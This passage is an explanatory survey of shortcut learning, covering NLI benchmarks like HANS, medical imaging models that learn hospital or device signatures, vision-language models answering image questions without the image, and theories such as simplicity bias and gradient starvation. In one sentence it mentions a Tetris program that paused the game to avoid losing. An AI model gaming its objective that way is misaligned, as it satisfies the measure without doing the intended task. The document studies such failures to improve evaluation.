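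Researchers now run the same kind of test on multiple-choice questions by hiding the question and showing only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) finds that models are much more accurate on items that they can also answer from the options alone. Models can also do this without relying on shallow clues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models and found that they also recalled facts and eliminated implausible options. Success on part of the input is good evidence of a shortcut in a classifier that only counts words, but weaker evidence in a model that can infer the likely question.

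### The word-overlap test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models use a shortcut involving both the premise and the hypothesis. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is usually entailed. They counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it, so a model that followed it would be right on 89% of these examples.

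Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. It has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The table shows the results for BERT, a language model from Google that McCoy and colleagues had trained further on MNLI. A model that guessed would score 50% in both columns.

| The rule predicts entailment if the hypothesis is | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
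|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but averaged about 55% on HANS. Its scores on the two halves of HANS show that it almost always answered "entailment" rather than guessing at random. Crowd workers were only 76% accurate on HANS, but they did equally well on both halves, so their mistakes had a different cause.

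McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the network's design. After they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100% with no loss on MNLI. Some of that improvement was narrow. When the added examples included passive premises that don't entail the hypothesis but none that do, BERT scored 0% on the missing type. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

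Models trained on MNLI in the same way still fail. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS examples. Large language models usually do the task without such training, and the evidence about them is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to do worse on pairs with less word overlap. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from the test sentences. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B then kept 63% of its advantage over guessing on MNLI, but only 29% on ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool earlier models. Some valid evidence, such as a negation, survives without nouns, but the difference between the datasets suggests that MNLI also contains shortcuts, or that the model memorized it.

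### The 2020 synthesis

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that these results from separate fields were examples of one phenomenon. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. Their examples also included a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital a scan came from and a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing.

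They placed shortcuts within a series of nested sets:

1. The largest set contains all possible decision rules, including useless ones.
2. Some of those rules fit the training data. This set includes rules that only work on the training examples themselves.
3. Some of the rules in the second set also work on new data from the same distribution. Shortcuts belong here.
4. Some of the rules in the third set still work when the distribution changes, as the intended solution does.

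A small experiment shows the difference between the last two sets. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network could have separated them by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. It scored well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned position.

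If a shortcut gives the correct label for every image that the distribution can produce, a test set drawn from that distribution can't reveal whether a model relies on it, however large the test set is. A model that uses the shortcut gets the same score as one that uses the intended rule. If the test set includes some exceptions to the correlation, worst-group accuracy can expose the shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues used hard examples in a similar way.

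Geirhos and colleagues proposed that a better test should have a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined correct answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. They also advised against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. They suggested that networks learn shortcuts because these are easier to learn than the intended rule. Later theoretical work made this idea more precise.

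Later surveys, such as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, refined this definition by distinguishing a correlation from a model's reliance on it, and real correlations from those produced by sampling. The word "nobody" predicts contradiction in SNLI because of how workers wrote their sentences, whereas cows do spend most of their time on grass. Texture fits these distinctions less well. A cat's fur is part of the cat, so a network that uses only the fur isn't relying on a spurious correlation in the same sense, but it fails to use the rest of the animal.

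### Whether a background is really spurious

If cows usually stand on grass, grass is evidence that an animal is a cow, so calling it spurious can seem wrong. Geirhos and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Gavrikov and colleagues likewise wrote in 2026 that such biases are neither good nor bad in themselves. For example, relying on text in an image helps a model read documents but also lets an attacker mislead it with a written label. The right features also vary by field. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images depend heavily on texture, which makes sense when the classes include farmland and housing.

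Probability theory supports part of this objection. Suppose cows and seals are equally common in a set of photographs, the visible animal favours "cow" by 50 to 1, and a beach background favours "seal" by 19 to 1. If the two are independent within each class, the odds multiply, and "cow" is still more likely by 50/19, or about 2.6 to 1. In fog, the animal might favour "cow" by only 5 to 1, which makes "seal" more likely by 19/5, or 3.8 to 1. "Seal" is then the best guess as long as the 19 to 1 ratio holds. On a coast where cattle graze on the beach, the ratio doesn't hold, and "seal" is the wrong guess.

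The objection is right that no feature is spurious in itself, but people usually build a model for a particular use. Beery and colleagues wanted to recognise the same species at new sites, where the link between particular backgrounds and particular animals no longer holds. Using context is also different from depending on it. People recognise objects faster when the objects are in their usual surroundings, as the 2020 synthesis notes, but their accuracy falls much less than a network's when the context is missing.

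The objection is weakest for sentence pairs, because entailment is a relation between two sentences. A rule that doesn't use the premise is not doing the task, even if it predicts the crowd workers' labels well. Gururangan and colleagues agreed that the clues don't make any single example wrong, and that "animal" does follow from "dog".

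## Failures in hospitals and in the field, from 2018

In the late 2010s, researchers mostly built special test sets to show that a model relied on a shortcut. In medicine, testing a model at another hospital can also reveal a shortcut, because hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and ways of labelling images. From 2018, several groups measured how much accuracy models lost at new hospitals, and a few also showed why.

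### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on new patients from the same hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana, which supplied no training data for this task. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

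| Training data | New patients, same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals was hardly better at finding pneumonia than the networks trained on one. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the other networks. It scored higher on the mixed test set because it could tell the hospitals apart, and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. That high score makes the network seem by far the best and makes its drop in Indiana seem the largest.

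A rule can score X-rays for pneumonia by hospital alone, giving every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly if both come from the expected hospital and wrongly if neither does. Otherwise the two scores tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore the average of the two percentages, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

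A network can follow such a rule only if it can recognise the hospital, which turned out to be easy. A CNN trained to do this identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped but weren't necessary. In a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Pathology models trained on tissue slides can also recognise the hospital.

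To test whether the pneumonia detectors used their ability to recognise the hospital, Zech and colleagues made five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same mix and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same mix but 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference in prevalence led the network to rely on which hospital an X-ray came from. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

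The difference in prevalence was partly real, since many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, but the labels also contributed to it. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, while the other two sources used stricter rules. Different labelling rules can therefore create a spurious correlation between hospital and disease.

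Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a CNN could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues found out why the CNN could do this only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

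Even two machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Scientific Reports* study of photoacoustic imaging, which combines light and ultrasound to show blood vessels. Neural networks identified with 100% accuracy which of four devices had made an image, and they used the device's identity to predict disease when the two were correlated.

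Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so external validation can't reveal them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large X-ray datasets when images with drains were excluded from the test. A model that relies on drains could do well wherever doctors treat pneumothorax and still miss the patients who need the diagnosis most, those who have just arrived in an emergency department.

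### COVID-19 models trained on two collections

In 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so many researchers trying to detect the disease combined a collection that contained only COVID-19 patients with one that contained none. Any systematic difference between two such collections predicts the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind to find out what they had learned. The positive examples were 408 X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and the negative examples came from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 X-rays from NIH.

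The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on new images from their own dataset and badly on images from the other one.

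DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations. Simpler networks lost as much accuracy, so the size of the model didn't explain the loss. The task might also have changed, because X-rays in scientific papers tend to show clear signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal lungs. But the gap remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

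They also tested for shortcuts directly by editing the images. X-rays carry a marker that shows the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the collections. In one pair of images, swapping the markers multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million and divided the odds for the positive patient by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually were in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

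The data also contained real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the image borders. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way in both datasets, so some of the accuracy that remained in Spain may have come from shortcuts. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

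DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that better data had made a large difference but changing the network's design had made little. They recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

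### What radiologists found in ChestX-ray14

Both groups used ChestX-ray14, whose labels also have faults. Software produced them by searching radiologists' reports for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this process often labeled uncertain findings as simply present or absent.

Early users treated these labels as correct. For *TieNet* (2018), two radiologists labelled 900 of the reports by hand and agreed well with each other. Such a check can show whether the software misread a report, but not whether the report fully describes the image. For example, a radiologist may leave out a finding that the patient's doctor already knows about.

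For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019), a radiologist reviewed about 700 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and a set of bone X-rays. For most findings in ChestX-ray14, the share of labelled images that showed the finding was 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation reported. Oakden-Rayner also found hidden stratification, in which one label covers groups of images that look quite different, such as collapsed lungs with and without a drain. A model's good average performance can then hide poor performance on one of these groups, as with Waterbirds.

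These errors affect test scores as well as training. If the test labels come from the same software, a network that reproduces the software's mistakes scores too high. Random errors in the test labels lower the score of a good model, and Zech and colleagues pointed out that such a model could do better at a new hospital with carefully checked labels. Nobody has shown how much of any particular gap between hospitals comes from wrong labels, so the evidence on label errors is weaker than the evidence on shortcuts.

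Radiologists also disagree, so later datasets collect several opinions. For *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), two radiologists re-read 565 images from another dataset, so their readings could be combined with the original label in a majority vote. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model extracted labels from reports, and three specialists checked each set of labels against the images without seeing the report. ChestX-ray14 is still in use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) combines it with two outside test sets that radiologists labelled.

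### Camera traps and satellite images

Outside medicine, the best-known measurements come from WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. Each dataset contains a shift that occurs in practice. In the camera-trap dataset, the test images come from different cameras from the training images. In the satellite dataset, a model classifies how a building or piece of land is used, and the test images are from later years than the training images. The table shows results for standard training.

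| Task and measure | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Animal species, accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Animal species, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use, accuracy | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% |

Macro F1 averages the results over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. It fell by a third at new cameras while plain accuracy barely changed, which suggests that performance dropped most on the rare species. On the satellite images, performance was worst in Africa, where few of the training images came from.

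Later models score higher but still do worse at new cameras. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2022), Sachin Goyal and colleagues adapted a large version of CLIP to the camera-trap data. The model's macro F1 was 59.9 at familiar cameras and 46.0 at new ones. The score at new cameras had risen by 15 points in under two years, but the gap between familiar and new cameras had shrunk only from 16 points to about 14.

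The WILDS scores don't show why the models did worse. New cameras differ in more than their backgrounds, as they did in Beery and colleagues' earlier study, and the mix of species also changes. In the satellite images, buildings change over the years, and a model that used no shortcuts would still do badly on a region with few training images.

### When the cause is unclear

Zech's and DeGrave's groups could trace failures to shortcuts because they changed the training data or the images and measured the effect. Most external validations only compare a model's score at its original hospital with its score at a new one. A lower score at the new hospital may come from a shortcut, sicker patients, different ward routines or a different definition of the disease.

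Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, sold a model that uses patients' records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

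Much of the gap between Epic's AUC and the one measured at Michigan may come from how sepsis was defined and which scores were counted, rather than from the move to a new hospital. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before sepsis began. When they included scores from up to three hours after it began, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. They also identified sepsis by clinical criteria, while Epic had relied on billing codes.

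The effect of timing has two possible explanations. By the time sepsis has begun, doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and a model that relies on those orders has learned a shortcut like the chest drain. But the patient is also sicker by then, so sepsis is easier to recognise from real signs. The AUCs are consistent with both explanations, and under either one, an alert that comes after the doctors have noticed isn't much use.

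*AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 28 studies of models that predict dangerous cooling during surgery. The average C-index, a ranking measure similar to AUC, was 0.84 in internal tests and 0.76 in external ones. Most of the models were built from a single hospital's past records, and many used measurements taken during the operation whose outcome they were meant to predict. Overfitting or differences in surgical practice could explain the drop just as well as shortcuts could.

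### Medical questions answered without the image

Vision-language models have brought a new version of the problem. Their makers often report scores on multiple-choice questions that combine a patient's history with an image, and researchers have checked whether the models need the image to answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six models on questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced.

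| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

The first two rows don't prove much, because a patient's history is legitimate evidence and a good doctor could often guess the diagnosis from it. The last row is harder to explain, since random guessing would score 20%. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20.0%. The model had apparently relied on which options appeared together, or had seen the questions in training. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% on these questions without images because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the right response.

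Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they took as a sign that models link images to answers without really interpreting them. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 was clearly using them. Its accuracy may have fallen partly because some of the new images were harder.

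In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing, across six medical and general benchmarks. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, which earns points on any multiple-choice test. They also trained a small language model, which can't process images, on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists. A model can evidently do well on that benchmark by learning how its questions are written.

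In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified some of the clues. The correct option is sometimes longer or more specific than the others, and when they rewrote 306 such questions to remove the difference, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Across 13 model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with the answer options alone. They then selected and repaired 1,000 questions, on which models scored 26.6% with the full input and 5.2% without the image. The latter is well below guessing, so the selection probably favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer.

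Other new benchmarks also make questions harder to answer from the text alone. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain scans, balanced the answers and removed the names of the source datasets. A model without images then scored only 5.1 points above guessing. On *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the images with blank ones cut the accuracy of five models by roughly 25%.

Removing the whole image can't show whether a model uses the diseased area, or lesion. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) therefore removed only the lesion and filled the gap with realistic tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. They tested nine commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

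The models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images that contained a lesion. After the lesion was removed, they still reported it in 41.1% to 61.6% of images. No model reported a lesion when the image was plain grey, so these answers came from something else in the image, perhaps the surrounding tissue or a visible instrument, and not from the question alone.

Some of the lesion may also have remained in the erased images. Two specialists examined 36 of them and still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time on the 20 images the specialists accepted as clear. The sample is small, but it suggests that imperfect editing explains only part of the result. The models also reported findings in 9.0% to 30.9% of unedited images that had no lesion, and these errors are closer to the ones they would make in use.

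Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on images with the lesions erased, and it then reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each pair from the same patient with a polyp in one image and none in the other, it did no better than the model they had started from.

### Auditing the data before training

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 patients from other patients, the property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. The method can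 only find shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, covers a wider range of properties. It checks how much each recorded property reveals about the label and how easily a model could detect it in the data. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026, the riskiest properties in a set of medical images were height, width and year of collection. In a set of health records, clinical specialty carried more risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. Image size also revealed the source of web photographs in Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments. Auditing a dataset can't show whether a model trained on it relies on such properties.

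### Models that held up

Not every model fails at a new site. Even in Zech and colleagues' study, the two networks each trained on data from a single hospital did about as well on Indiana patients as on patients from their own hospital, although the small number of pneumonia cases in Indiana could have hidden a modest drop in performance.

*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *JAMA Network Open* of a model that predicts delirium, a state of sudden confusion, partly from doctors' and nurses' notes. The model had an AUC of 0.94 at Mount Sinai Hospital, where its developers trained it, and 0.91 in live use at Mount Sinai Morningside, without retraining. Patients at Morningside were older and differed in other ways, but both hospitals belong to the same health system and may keep records in similar ways.

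After Morningside began using the model, the monthly rate of detected delirium rose from 9.23% to 19.59%, though the patients before and after weren't quite comparable. Only 25.9% of the patients the model flagged had delirium, so staff handled many false alarms. The study didn't show shorter stays or fewer complications.

The strongest counter-evidence is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists working without it, without an increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant.

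The trial measured how well radiologists and software worked together in routine screening, which a benchmark score can't show. Random assignment made the two groups of women comparable, so differences between patients don't explain the result. The model may still use shortcuts that happen to work in Swedish screening, and a country with different equipment or screening routines would need its own test.

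## Why training favours the shortcut, theory from 2020

The background is useful evidence when the animal is hard to see, as with the cows and seals in fog. But in Waterbirds, networks relied on the background even though the bird is in plain view. From 2020, several groups tried to explain this with small artificial datasets and proofs about simplified networks. Some explanations concern the order in which a network learns features, and others concern the solution it reaches at the end of training.

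### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to work out the label. Four standard image networks trained on these images used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the images did not change the networks' outputs, yet one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

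Researchers call this preference for simple rules simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature alone. If every positive example has a value above zero and every negative one a value below, the boundary needs only one piece. If the classes alternate in seven bands, it needs six.

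In another test, a single cut on the simple feature gave the right label for only 95% of examples, while any one of the seven-band features was enough to label every example correctly. Small networks trained on these data scored about 95% on new examples and did not use the seven-band features. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even in-distribution.

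Their proof covers a narrower case, in which a single-cut feature and a three-band feature are both always right and all the other features are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After a fixed number of steps from small random weights, the weights on the single-cut feature exceed those on the three-band feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. For a simple feature that is sometimes wrong, the evidence is only experimental. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work also lacked a general definition of a feature, and they supplied one for networks of this kind.

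Shah and colleagues only hypothesised that spurious features are usually the simple ones, and none of this shows that they are. Sometimes simplicity bias favours the core feature. In experiments in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), images of digits carried an extra pixel that predicted the label. When the pixel was faint, ordinary gradient descent mainly learned the digit and did better than Muon, a newer training method that learns features more evenly. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent mainly learned the pixel and did worse.

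The amount of data may also matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, using a rule plus corrections for the labels it gets wrong. If a simple rule is right 95% of the time, the corrections take about 0.29 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to write down therefore gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order that this theory predicts. But if the training data contain no exceptions to the simple rule, the longer rule never gives a shorter description, however much data there is.

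### A worked example with logistic regression

Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the effect of training is easier to see. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score and turns the score into a probability. The label *y* is +1 or −1. The core feature always equals *y*, while the spurious feature equals 5*y* in 95% of examples and −5*y* in the other 5%.

With a weight *w*₁ on the core feature and *w*₂ on the spurious one, the score in favour of the right label is

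- *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ for majority examples,
- *w*₁ − 5*w*₂ for minority examples.

Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so this probability is 0.5 for every example. The average pull, which is the gradient with its sign reversed, is

- 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on the core weight,
- 0.5 × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25 on the spurious weight.

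The ratio is 1 to 4.5, but the spurious weight also multiplies an input of size 5, so after one step the spurious feature contributes 22.5 times as much to the score as the core feature does. The table shows the model's training when each step changes the weights by a tenth of the pull.

| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Probability of right label, majority | Probability of right label, minority | Pull on core weight |
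|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 76% | 25% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 94% | 9% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 96% | 22% | 0.08 |

After ten steps, the model fits the majority examples well, so they contribute little to the gradient. Each minority example still contributes a lot, but these examples make up only 5% of the data, and the total gradient on the core weight has fallen to about a fifth of its starting value. The core weight therefore grows slowly, and it outweighs the spurious feature in the minority examples only after about 240 steps. Until then, the model has 95% accuracy on average and 0% in the worst group.

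If the spurious feature also had size 1, the first pulls would be 0.5 and 0.45, and the model would classify every example correctly after a single step. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a general condition for linear models of this type. The spurious feature dominates learning if its size times 2α − 1 exceeds the core feature's size, where α is the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature predicts the label correctly. In the example, the spurious feature has size 5, so the product is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, well above the core feature's size of 1.

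### Gradient starvation

The slowdown in the worked example is a case of gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea to features that differ in strength. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

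They proved that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when there are two classes, the two features overlap slightly in the examples, and training minimises cross-entropy (the error measure used in the worked example) plus a small penalty on large weights. The proof also assumes the kernel regime, a mathematical limit in which the network is so wide that its internal features barely change during training. In real networks these features do change, so the proof describes real networks only approximately.

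Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can get every answer right by following the arrows. Once it does, its error is close to zero, so almost nothing in training pushes it to learn chess, even though the positions contain all the information it would need.

Their best evidence from real images comes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Standard training gave 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% in the worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps well-fitted examples contributing to the gradient, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. The theory predicts this result, although the researchers tuned four settings of the penalty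 for this task.

A second test, on coloured digits, is weaker evidence for starvation. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of the labels, while colour matches 80% to 90% of them in the training data. Colour is therefore the better predictor during training, and the label errors alone could explain why a network relies on it.

### Statistical and geometric skews

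In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether a model would use a spurious feature even on easy tasks. In the tasks they studied, the core feature always predicts the correct label and has the same distribution in training and in use. The spurious feature takes only two values and, within each class, is independent of the core feature. The input also keeps the two features separate. A linear classifier can therefore solve the task perfectly without the spurious feature.

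The worked example meets all these conditions. If training continues forever, logistic regression on such data approaches the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. In the worked example, that boundary does not depend on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two reasons why models rely on such features anyway.

One reason is statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a finite time. The first steps build up the spurious weight, and later gradients are too small to remove its influence quickly. The paper proves that, for linear classifiers trained with a similar error measure, the spurious feature's contribution relative to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. The contribution is also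 larger when the spurious correlation is stronger.

To test this on neural networks, they started with data in which the spurious feature did not predict the label, then duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Exact copies don't move the max-margin boundary, so any change must come from the training process. The networks trained with the copies relied more on the spurious feature.

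The other reason, geometric skew, would remain even if training never stopped. Max-margin training finds the smallest weights that classify every example with a score of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images through the core feature requires larger weights, probably because a larger collection contains more difficult cases. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the many majority examples and the core feature for the few minority examples.

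Let *r* be the size of the core weights needed for the minority examples alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature has size 1, its weight *w* in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

When *r* is 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a score of 1 to −0.2 or less, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. As *r* approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero and the classifier stops relying on the spurious feature. The bounds are proved for linear classifiers, but the finding that larger datasets need larger weights comes from measurements on real images.

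Later studies differ on how much the max-margin preference matters. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on a task with a core feature that predicts the label perfectly, until the training error was around one billionth. The models still used the spurious feature for the majority group and overfitted the minority group. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the max-margin preference. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that spurious features dominate even when the margin is controlled, so the max-margin preference can't be the only cause.

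### Predictivity and availability

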